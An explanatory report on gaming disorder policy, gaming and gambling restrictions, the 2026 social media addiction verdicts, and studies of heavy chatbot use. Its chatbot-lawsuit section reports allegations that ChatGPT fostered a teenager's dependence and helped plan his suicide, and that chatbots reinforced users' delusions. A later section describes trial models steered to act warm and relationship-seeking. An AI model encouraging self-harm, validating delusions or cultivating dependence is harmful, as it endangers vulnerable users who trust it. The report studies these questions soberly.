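China did the most on the clinical side. Its health authorities published an expert consensus on gaming disorder in 2019 and added the disorder to national treatment guidelines in 2020, although only a few leading hospitals offered training. Italy's health and education ministries agreed to act in February 2019, three months before the WHO vote, and the country planned to identify people at risk as part of its 2020 to 2025 prevention plan. Switzerland had considered excessive gaming a concern since 2012, and its universities had been training clinicians for about a decade.

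The other three countries had done less. Australia had no national strategy, and its professional colleges for psychiatrists and addiction specialists had issued no guidelines. India had few clinics for behavioral addictions. The United States had no national guideline either, but many state agencies had trained clinicians, and organizations that already treated gambling problems were well placed to help.

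Specialist services in Japan, Germany and elsewhere had also been growing before the listing. South Korea has not adopted the diagnosis, yet about 40 of its 60 regional addiction centers treat gaming problems, according to KoreaGameDesk, a trade publication. The country's mental health law names alcohol, drugs, gambling and the internet but not games, so a players' association is challenging the practice. Demand from patients and families seems to have done at least as much as the listing to create services.

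The evidence on treatment has also grown, and there are now enough studies of non-drug treatments to combine in a meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Interventions on Gaming Disorder* (Ock, Lee and colleagues). *Gaming disorder prevention among adolescents in Japan* (Kobayashi, Sasaki and Shimizu, 2026) describes a German randomized trial of a prevention program for adolescents at risk of gaming or internet use disorders. After 12 months, symptoms had fallen by 39.8 percent in the program group and 27.7 percent in the control group. The program helped, but most of the improvement also happened without it, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many adolescents developed a disorder.

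### Whether the listing led to limits on play

Several Asian governments restricted gaming long before the WHO recognized gaming disorder. The table draws on *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), and work by Kobayashi and colleagues.

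| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Thailand | Night curfew on online gaming |
| From 2005 | China | Standards for "anti-addiction" systems in online games |
| 2011 | Vietnam | Ban on online gaming from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. |
| 2011 | South Korea | Ban on online gaming for under-16s from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| May 2019 | WHO | Member states adopt ICD-11 |
| November 2019 | China | Under-18s limited to 90 minutes a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and none from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. |
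| 2020 | Kagawa, Japan | Local ordinance to restrict adolescents' gaming time |
| September 2021 | China | Under-18s limited to 8–9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays |
| End of 2021 | South Korea | End of the night-time ban |
| January 2022 | WHO | ICD-11 takes effect |

The listing cannot have caused the rules that came before it. China's 2019 limits are less clear, because they began before ICD-11 took effect but five months after the vote to adopt it. The vote may have given officials a useful argument, but China had already been tightening its rules on games for well over a decade. South Korea ended its ban after the listing, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the listing simply led to stricter rules.

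A better explanation is that the same public worry about games produced both the limits and the diagnosis. WHO had convened its experts partly because member states were concerned. *Moral panic and gaming disorder* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,000 people in South Korea. Those who thought worse of young people, or felt more responsible for protecting them from media, tended to have more negative views of games. People with such views were more likely to support treating gaming problems as a disease. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot establish which attitude came first. The critic Christopher Ferguson co-wrote the paper.

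### South Korea's dispute over the diagnosis

South Korean law requires the government to base its national disease classification on the international one, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Game Addiction = Disease' Introduction Approaches... Social Consensus Is 'Absent'*. In 2019 the health ministry thought it might be able to officially manage gaming addiction as a disease by 2026. The government set up a body of officials, doctors, industry representatives and others to discuss the issue.

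South Korea's health and culture ministries never agreed on whether to adopt the gaming disorder diagnosis. The health ministry and psychiatrists wanted to adopt it, but the culture ministry and the games industry argued that the medical evidence was too weak and that the label would damage an industry responsible for 70 percent of the country's content exports. *Gaming disorder's potential medical classification in Korea rouses heated debate* describes a September 2024 debate in Seoul at which psychiatrists cited their own patients as evidence that the diagnosis was necessary. Park Jong-hyun, a law professor, told The Korea Times (2024) that the country should think for itself "rather than blindly following the WHO".

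South Korea's legal duty to follow the ICD became part of the argument. In July 2024, the lawmaker Kang Yoo-jung proposed that the national classification only have to "refer to" the ICD, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Mandatory Disease Code for Gaming Disorder Not Enforced"…Statistics Act Amendment Proposed*. Statistics Korea, which manages the classification, reportedly held that WHO's rules did not allow a country to adopt some codes and leave out others.

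In February 2025, at its 13th meeting, South Korea's consultative body on gaming disorder gave up on a common position and decided to submit its members' opinions separately. It has since dissolved, according to Asia Business Daily's *Is Gaming Disorder a Disease*. Statistics Korea had already said in 2024 that it would not revise the country's disease classification to reflect ICD-11 until 2030. South Korea has had a national gaming curfew and public treatment centers without adopting the diagnosis.

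### How well the playing limits worked

Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of survey answers that found no reduction in playing time from South Korea's night-time gaming ban. This result is not conclusive, because self-reported playing time is often inaccurate. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that the ban did not help adolescents' sleep or mental health.

Zendle's team avoided that problem by using records of actual play. Unity, whose software many developers use to make games, provided anonymous data on 7 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion player profiles in China. The data covered the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the November 2019 limits began. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

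Heavy play rose slightly after the limits, from 0.77 percent of profiles in an average week to 0.88 percent, an odds ratio of 1.14. Before seeing the data, the researchers had decided that an odds ratio would have to reach 2 to matter in practice, so they did not conclude that the policy had backfired. Russia, Poland, Sweden and several other countries without such a policy had bigger increases over the same weeks. Heavy play also did not fall among 10,000 profiles that were active in every week of the study, and it did not fall overall after China tightened the rules in 2021.

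The weakness is that Unity's data did not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors were also 6.4 percent of the players in Unity's data, were as likely as adults to play heavily, and all stopped playing heavily when the limits began, the share of heavy players would have fallen from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent. That drop is less than half as large as the increase that occurred, so normal changes in adults' play could easily have hidden the effect even if the limits had ended all heavy play by minors.

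Unity's data also come mainly from games by small companies, which may not have enforced the rules as strictly as Tencent did. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge both limitations but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy did not work. Their results are good evidence that heavy play did not fall among Unity's users overall, but weak evidence about minors.

In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang (2026) used a national survey that recorded ages to study the stricter 2021 limits, comparing changes among 16- and 17-year-olds with changes among 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the rules did not cover. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang estimated that the limits cut high school students' internet use by 56 minutes a day, or about a fifth. The share who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58 percent.

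Wang found that the extra time brought no detectable improvement in grades, no clear increase in studying or gain in physical health, and some signs of worse mental well-being. He also examined the mock college entrance exam scores of 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou. Students who had turned 18 earlier in the school year had spent more days free of the limits, but this had no consistent effect on their scores. The comparison with older students may understate the limits' effects, because an 18-year-old may also play less when his younger friends have to log off.

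After the 2021 limits on minors' online gaming, many players switched to other activities on their phones. Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* analyzed app data and found that use of gaming apps fell while use of social media and e-books rose. *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 430 young people who had played for at least two hours a day before the limits. When they could not play, 59 percent watched short videos and 36 percent played sports. About 85 percent said they complied, while 14 percent used a relative's identity to keep playing and 3 percent rented an account.

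Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objected that Zhou's team had left out the 2019 limits, which already applied. Under those limits, anyone under 18 who played online for two hours on an ordinary school day was already breaking the rules. In reply, Zhou's team analyzed a larger sample of 2,715 students, of whom 93.6 percent reported complying, and their average playing time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the 2021 rules allow only three hours of online play in an ordinary week. The total may include offline games, which the rules do not cover, or the students may have overstated their compliance.

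Yang and colleagues followed 459 rural adolescents for a year and reached a favorable conclusion. Among those who scored above a cut-off for smartphone addiction, weekly play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours and the average score dropped below the cut-off. However, the study had no comparison group, and it began in September 2021, when the stricter limits were already in force. People chosen for unusually high scores also tend to score lower the next time, even without a change in policy.

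In 2022, a Chinese industry committee with government links declared that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved", according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). The committee cited the fact that more than 75 percent of young gamers now played for less than three hours a week. Wang reports that about 68 percent were already below that level before the 2021 rules took full effect. Neither manual defines the disorder by hours played, so a drop in playing time does not show that young gamers have recovered.

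Limits may help older students more. Barwick, Chen and colleagues estimated in *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* that extending the three-hour weekly limit to Chinese college students would raise their starting wages by 0.9 percent. No such limit exists for these students, so the researchers projected its effect from how app use affected students and their roommates. Kagawa's local government reported slightly less gaming dependence after its ordinance but did not test whether the change could be due to chance.

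### Responsible gambling and rules for the product

Governments can also regulate the product instead of the player, and the history of gambling has more examples of this. For years, the usual alternative was "responsible gambling", under which people are expected to control themselves and companies are expected to help them. Under its best-known version, the Reno model of 2004, the decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who should have enough information to make it. Typical measures are warnings, voluntary deposit limits and self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask a company to refuse their bets.

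Voluntary tools have a reasonable rationale, since most adults who gamble never develop a problem and the tools leave them free to continue. Singapore opened its casino resorts without an increase in the estimated rate of gambling disorder, which supporters can cite as a success for responsible gambling measures. But the state also charges citizens to enter the casinos and lets families apply to have a relative barred, and neither restriction depends on the gambler's self-control. Voluntary limits are a weak safeguard for people with gambling disorder because repeated failure to cut down is one of its symptoms.

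Britain has increasingly put limits on the games themselves. In 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on betting-shop machines from £100 to £2. Since 2021, each spin of an online slot game has had to last at least 2.5 seconds, and companies may not celebrate a "win" that is smaller than the player's stake. In 2025 the government capped online slot stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for people under 25.

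Together, the stake and speed limits cap how much a player can stake in an hour. Without the speed limit, there would be no hourly cap. At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour, so a 30-year-old can stake at most £7,200 an hour on one game and a 20-year-old £2,880. Most of that money comes back as winnings. The limits apply to everyone, so a player can benefit from them without having a diagnosis or even noticing a problem.

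Product rules have drawbacks too. They restrict people who gamble safely, and they may send some heavy gamblers to unlicensed sites. Zendle and colleagues mention this concern about cryptocurrency gambling sites, which often fail to check who their customers are. Product rules also help only if the regulator enforces them. Zendle and colleagues cite a finding that many games in Belgium still sold gambling-like loot boxes despite a legal ban.

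Critics of the gambling industry argue that a disease label makes rules on gambling products harder to pass. With that label, a company can blame the vulnerability of the estimated 0.5 percent of American adults with gambling disorder and present its machines as safe for everyone else. The DSM-5 criteria fit the company's account well because they describe only the gambler.

Games companies lobbied against a diagnosis, which complicates the argument that one protects companies from blame. KoreaGameDesk warned developers that adopting the diagnosis in South Korea could bring insurance mandates and new regulation. A diagnosis can both shift blame to users and attract regulators, and which effect is stronger may depend on the rules an industry already faces.

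Supporters of the diagnosis reply that it helps people get care. Cognitive behavioral therapy can help people with gambling disorder, and a doctor who knows the diagnosis is more likely to offer it. Treatment and product rules are also compatible. Since April 2025, British gambling companies have had to pay a levy of 0.1 to 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings. The government assigns half of the money to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. But most people with gambling disorder never seek professional help, whereas a stake limit applies to them from their first spin.

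## Addiction claims in court, with and without a listed diagnosis

Courts can rule on addiction claims before psychiatrists agree on a diagnosis. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, although neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11 lists social media addiction. People who sue chatbot companies also have no ICD-11 diagnosis to cite, unlike those who sue game companies, who can cite gaming disorder.

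### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and harmed her as a result. In a product-design case, she argues that the product itself was defective, however careful the company was. The Los Angeles social media cases went forward mainly on negligence. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees them, also allowed a new kind of claim, that the companies failed to warn young users of a foreseeable risk of addiction.

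An addiction diagnosis could help a plaintiff prove injury, but without one she can still claim for depression, anxiety or emotional distress. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), a ruling on expert evidence, Judge Kuhl noted that California juries may award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. The social media companies wanted a stricter rule for medical causes. At a hearing in October 2025, Kuhl asked their lawyer how the law should distinguish a distressed person who sees a doctor from one who doesn't (Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025)).

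Causation has two parts. *General causation* means that the product can cause this type of harm in at least some people, and *specific causation* means that it did so in the plaintiff. A diagnosis proves neither. The ICD-11 entry for gaming disorder, for example, describes how a person plays without identifying any game as the cause. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company was the only cause, since the test in California is whether its conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Kuhl gave the example of a woman who becomes depressed after her employer wrongly fires her during her divorce. The jury has to decide how much of her depression is the employer's fault.

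A diagnosis could matter most for expert evidence. California judges must exclude expert opinions that are speculative or based on material that cannot support them. The companies argued that nobody could give reliable evidence about a disorder that medicine does not recognize.

### How the judge treated the missing diagnosis

The companies asked Kuhl to exclude all 11 of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. They pointed out that one of the experts, Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, had admitted that neither manual recognizes social media addiction. Kuhl ruled that this alone was not a reason to bar an expert from testifying that the condition exists. The companies could bring up the manuals when they cross-examined Lembke.

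Kuhl relied on an earlier case about a railway worker who died of lymphoma. A California appeals court had let an expert testify that diesel exhaust was a likely cause, even though an international cancer agency had not reached that conclusion. The court reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their chance in court just because the medical literature is unfinished. Kuhl likewise treated the DSM as a respected source that a qualified expert may disagree with.

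Judge Kuhl's job was to check whether the experts' methods were good enough for a jury to hear. She could not choose between competing experts, and she did not decide that social media addiction is real. She admitted 10 of the 11 experts and excluded a Danish psychologist who had given no methodology for her opinions, according to Law.com's *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). Kuhl also barred experts from telling the jury what the companies had intended.

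Lawyers at DLA Piper argued for a stricter approach in Law360, a legal news service. They said that courts and regulators often look to the DSM when deciding whether to recognize a mental disorder, and that many government benefits require a DSM diagnosis. They also contrasted the bad grades that might result from too much time online with the jail, homelessness and overdoses that can result from drug addiction. A fixed list makes courts more predictable, but the American Psychiatric Association and WHO can disagree for years about the same behavior, as they have about gaming.

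### What the experts meant by addiction

Lembke defined addiction as compulsive use of a substance, or compulsive engagement in a behavior, despite harmful consequences. She identified it by "the 4 Cs" (control, compulsion, craving and consequences) along with tolerance and withdrawal, which she described as shorthand for the DSM-5's criteria for substance use disorders. She also cited a nine-question Social Media Disorder Scale, which its developers based on the DSM-5's nine criteria for internet gaming disorder. The courtroom argument about Instagram therefore drew partly on criteria first written for drugs and then adapted for gaming. Internet gaming disorder is still only a proposed diagnosis, which limits the scale's authority.

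The companies objected that Lembke's definition could turn almost any pleasure into an addiction, including reading Victorian novels. Kuhl thought they had misrepresented Lembke's testimony. When their lawyer asked about a runner who gets irritable after missing a run, Lembke said she would not diagnose addiction, because the lawyer had not described compulsive running or any harm from it.

Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who specializes in adolescents, used the word more loosely. She said that social media "addiction", "overuse", "problematic use" and "compulsive use" were equivalent disorders. Kuhl regarded the companies' complaint about this as an argument over words. That may be fair for a ruling on whether Bagot could testify, but the choice of term affects how many cases are counted, because many people have trouble with an activity without losing control of it.

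The evidence on causation also had gaps. Gary Goldfield, another expert, reviewed meta-analyses and applied the Bradford Hill criteria. Epidemiologists use these nine considerations, such as the strength of a link and whether the supposed cause came first, to judge whether the link is causal. Many of the studies were surveys taken at a single point in time. Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician, accepted that someone could credibly read one such survey as showing that sadness leads to social media use, though he thought it more likely that each contributes to the other. The companies also cited a report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

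The companies' best point was that Bagot could not name a study in which two groups saw the same posts with different features. This mattered because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiffs had to blame features such as endless scrolling rather than the videos themselves. Kuhl answered that if studies find harm regardless of content, this suggests that the features are responsible. That may be enough to let an expert testify, but it is weak as science, because a study that does not control for content cannot separate the effects of content from those of the features. An experiment that switched off autoplay for half of its participants would be much better evidence.

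### The case against Meta and YouTube

The first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps lawyers judge what similar claims are worth. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

She testified that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to CPR's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers said that design features such as endless feeds had hooked her and worsened her mental health. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is complicated and cannot be linked to a single app.

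The experts spoke of addiction more readily than the therapists who had treated K.G.M. Lembke told the jury that extensive published research confirmed that people could become addicted to social media. Bagot said that 25 to 30 percent of the nearly 12,000 adolescents in a long-running American study were addicted to it. The defense pointed out that no other professional in K.G.M.'s long medical history had diagnosed her with social media addiction (California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*). One therapist testified that social media addiction was not a recognized diagnosis and that she had no opinion on whether Instagram had caused K.G.M.'s anxiety and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance). She added that problematic use can appear through other disorders, according to Daily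 Journal's *Therapist says social media addiction not recognized diagnosis* (2026).

Bagot's figure is high enough to deserve suspicion. Estimates of gaming disorder vary widely with the questions asked and the cut-off used, and there is no reason to expect estimates of social media addiction to be different. But the jury did not need to know how many teenagers were addicted, because it was deciding what had happened to one teenager.

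### The verdict and the damages

On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury found both companies negligent, according to Fortune (2026). The questions it answered are in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). In plain language, the form for Meta asked:

1. Was Meta negligent in how it designed or ran Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
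3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have given one?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions, none of which contains the word "addiction" or mentions a diagnosis. A juror who doubted that social media addiction exists could therefore have voted for the plaintiff, even though addiction was central to her story and news reports called the result an addiction verdict.

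The jury found on a separate *Verdict Form* covering damages that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which allowed it to award the plaintiff $3 million in punitive damages on top of $3 million in compensation. Daily Journal reports that the jurors assigned Meta 70 percent of the compensation and $2.1 million of the punitive damages, with Google owing the rest. That comes to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. The jury split 10 to 2 on negligence, and California requires only nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case.

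Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on June 9. She again rejected the argument that Section 230 protected the companies (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)), and she rejected a First Amendment defense (MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026)). According to extracts from her ruling published by the plaintiff's lawyers, Kuhl found enough evidence that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor in the harm, that Meta had never adequately warned minors, and that it had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for their safety (Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026)).

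Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026). The appeal matters more than the $6 million award because a jury verdict does not bind other courts, whereas a published appeals ruling on whether Section 230 covers design features would guide trial judges throughout California.

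### Other social media cases

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety. State prosecutors had brought the case, and the penalty was $375 million. ABC News reports that Meta planned to appeal this verdict too.

No second Los Angeles case had reached a verdict by the start of December 2026. A 15-year-old from Florida was due to go to trial in July, but he settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta, which paid him nothing. His lawyers mentioned the strain of a trial lasting several weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

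Jury selection for the next trial began in late October. Two teenagers said the companies' addictive designs had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. YouTube and TikTok had already settled, and Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled on November 2, which ended the trial before any evidence was heard, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). The settlements suggest the companies saw a risk in going to trial, but they do not show who would have won.

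In Tennessee, another jury heard claims against Meta, and the argument was again partly about the word "addiction." A Meta safety executive said she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). A psychologist testified that his field widely accepts that social media can cause behavior that looks like addiction, and said it was a challenge for 15 to 20 percent of his patients (Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told*). People who see a psychologist are not typical users, so that share is weak evidence about the general population.

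State attorneys general are also jointly suing Meta in federal court. They accuse it of breaking consumer-protection laws by using features it knew harmed young users and by misleading the public about them. The states can claim that Meta misled the public without diagnosing anyone, because that claim concerns what the company knew and said. After a hearing in June 2026, the judge refused to keep documents sealed merely because they were confidential or proprietary. In related federal litigation, a judge barred some of the companies' expert testimony in March, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

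### Video games, where a diagnosis exists

Lawsuits over gaming addiction began before either gaming diagnosis existed. Craig Smallwood of Hawaii sued the maker of the online game Lineage II, saying he had played for about 20,000 hours and could no longer function normally. In 2010 a federal judge let his negligence claims go forward, three years before the DSM-5 listed internet gaming disorder as a proposed diagnosis.

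In 2019, parents in Quebec applied for permission to bring a class action against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Their lawyers cited WHO's recognition of gaming disorder. One of the children had reportedly played for more than 7,700 hours in less than two years. The Superior Court authorized the class action in December 2022. At that stage, a Quebec judge decides only whether there is an arguable case, so the parents did not have to prove that Fortnite is addictive or had harmed any particular child. WHO's recognition helps such an argument because it makes it hard for a company to dismiss the idea of a gaming disorder as frivolous.

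At a full trial, the listing could help either side. A child who meets the ICD-11 definition has an injury with an official name, and the plaintiff's experts would face fewer questions about whether they invented it. But the company's lawyers could check the child against each criterion in the definition. A boy who spent thousands of dollars on a game but kept up his schoolwork and friendships, and was not markedly distressed, might not qualify, and the company could present this as proof that he was unharmed. In the United States, the company could add that the DSM-5 still lists the disorder as a condition for further study.

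Gaming research has also helped plaintiffs in the social media cases. Bagot cited brain studies of internet gaming addiction to argue that behavioral addictions work in similar ways, and the Los Angeles Superior Court allowed the argument. A disorder listed for one activity can therefore support a claim about another, at least by analogy.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known chatbot suits are about deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to artificial characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become dependent on the chatbots and withdrawn from his life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other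 families.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four were about suicides, and the other three were about users who said ChatGPT had reinforced their delusions or caused breakdowns. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and attorneys general from other states sued OpenAI later that year.

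Many of these complaints include dependence among several alleged harms, so the table separates the claims to avoid counting every complaint as an addiction case.

| Claim | What the plaintiff says went wrong | Whether dependence has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The user could not stop, or gave up other people and activities for the chatbot | Yes, it is the injury |
| Suicide | The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to direct the user to help | No, though it may explain why the user trusted the chatbot |
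| Delusion | The chatbot agreed with false beliefs and strengthened them | No, though long use may have made it worse |
| Bad advice | The chatbot gave dangerous information, for example about medicine | No, one answer can be enough |

Whether the families win or lose the suicide cases, the outcome would not establish whether chatbots are addictive, because harmful replies and dependence can occur separately. Someone who asks a single medical question and follows a dangerous answer is not dependent on the chatbot, while a woman who loses her job after talking to a companion chatbot for six hours a day may never have received a harmful reply.

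A suit about dependence alone would be harder to win, partly because the injury is less obvious than a death. Such plaintiffs could use the K.G.M. verdict as a model, describing the depression or lost schooling that followed and leaving experts to name the condition. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* quotes Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer, who saw the social media verdicts as a signal to generative AI companies too. She said companies need engineering that can prove they follow their own safety policies.

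K.G.M.'s case is an imperfect model for claims about chatbots. Kuhl could separate Instagram's features from its users' posts. With a chatbot, the wording of a reply may be the feature that keeps someone talking, so design and content are hard to separate. But the company's own system wrote the reply, which makes it harder for the company to use a law that protects it from liability for other people's words. Newer state laws on companion chatbots may also give plaintiffs claims that K.G.M. did not have.

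### How narrowly to use the word

Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, thinks that people who want to hold platforms accountable should use "addiction" sparingly. In a newsletter quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise That* (2026), she writes that a small number of people cannot stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for them, but not for the vast majority of users, including children.

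Nesi argues that using the word "addiction" precisely strengthens accountability. She credits the narrow claim, about users whose use is compulsive and impairing, with prompting lawsuits and pressure from regulators. Applying the label to average use, she says, would shift attention from product design to individual diagnoses and weaken the case against the platforms. In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick agrees with her about the word but uses her argument to attack the verdicts, which he considers a threat to the open internet.

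The plaintiffs' experts supported a broader use of the term "addiction." Christakis argued that researchers already recognize social media addiction and problematic use, and that the American Psychiatric Association describes "technology addiction" in material outside its manual. If loss of control and continued use despite harm are what matter, a doctor who sees them has little reason to wait for a committee. A narrow definition also leaves out people who are harmed but not severely enough to qualify. And it helps companies, since the Meta executive in Tennessee could admit to "problematic use" while doubting that there was any addiction.

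Nesi is probably right about credibility. Jurors who hear an expert say that a quarter of teenagers are addicted may think of teenagers they know who seem fine, but they would find it much harder to dismiss evidence about one girl who could not stop. Nesi's account of what drives the lawsuits is less certain, because the Los Angeles jury held two companies liable after answering seven questions, none of which was about addiction. A jury could be asked the same questions in a case where the plaintiff was harmed but not addicted.

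## What studies of heavy chatbot use have found

The experts in the Los Angeles social media cases relied heavily on surveys taken at a single point in time. The evidence on chatbots is somewhat better, because several teams have run randomized trials and others have followed users for about a year. Most of these studies measured loneliness and emotional reliance, so they are less useful for judging compulsive use or reliance on chatbots for thinking.

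Randomized trials assign people to treatments by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Observational studies can cover longer periods and heavier use, but it is harder to separate the effects of a chatbot from the reasons people turned to it.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers

In the best-known trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks and were told to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

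Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use. By the end they were slightly less lonely on average, but they saw slightly less of other people. ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison, and holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect.

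People who spent more time with the chatbot each day did worse on all four measures, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people | 0–5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 |

These links are small but statistically significant. They do not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to keep talking. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove that problem. To test the effect of heavy use directly, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use, such as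 five minutes or an hour a day.

Participants in this trial also used the chatbot fairly lightly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence about someone who talks to a companion for four hours every night.

The effects of the different chatbots are unsettled. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, at least at average levels of use. But the abstract of another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the team recruited 2,539 participants, so fewer than two in five finished the trial.

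### Trials with other comparison groups

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they said the activity had affected their relationships.

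Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied to a follow-up had kept using Replika (22 percent), while 40 of the 65 word-game players had kept playing (62 percent). This counts against the idea that a companion chatbot makes most people who try it dependent. But these participants had not sought out a companion. Most people who try gambling don't develop a disorder either, and a trial with 78 people in its chatbot group could easily miss a small minority at risk.

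Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 chatbot users who were more vulnerable, for example because they were lonelier or had more mental health problems. These users reported no greater social effects than the others, but the group is too small to rule out a difference. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, and those effects tended to be positive.

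Chandra and colleagues ran a five-week trial with 149 people. They encouraged 89 of them to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the rest used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, so the two can change separately. This group also came to like spending time with other people more.

The largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 British participants, 89 percent of whom finished. It used versions of an AI model, some altered to act warm and seek a relationship and others to act cool and formal. For four weeks, each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British politics.

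Compared with the cooler versions, the warmer ones left people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and increased their interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points. But people found the warmer versions less engaging as the weeks went by, and their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who got the cooler versions. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

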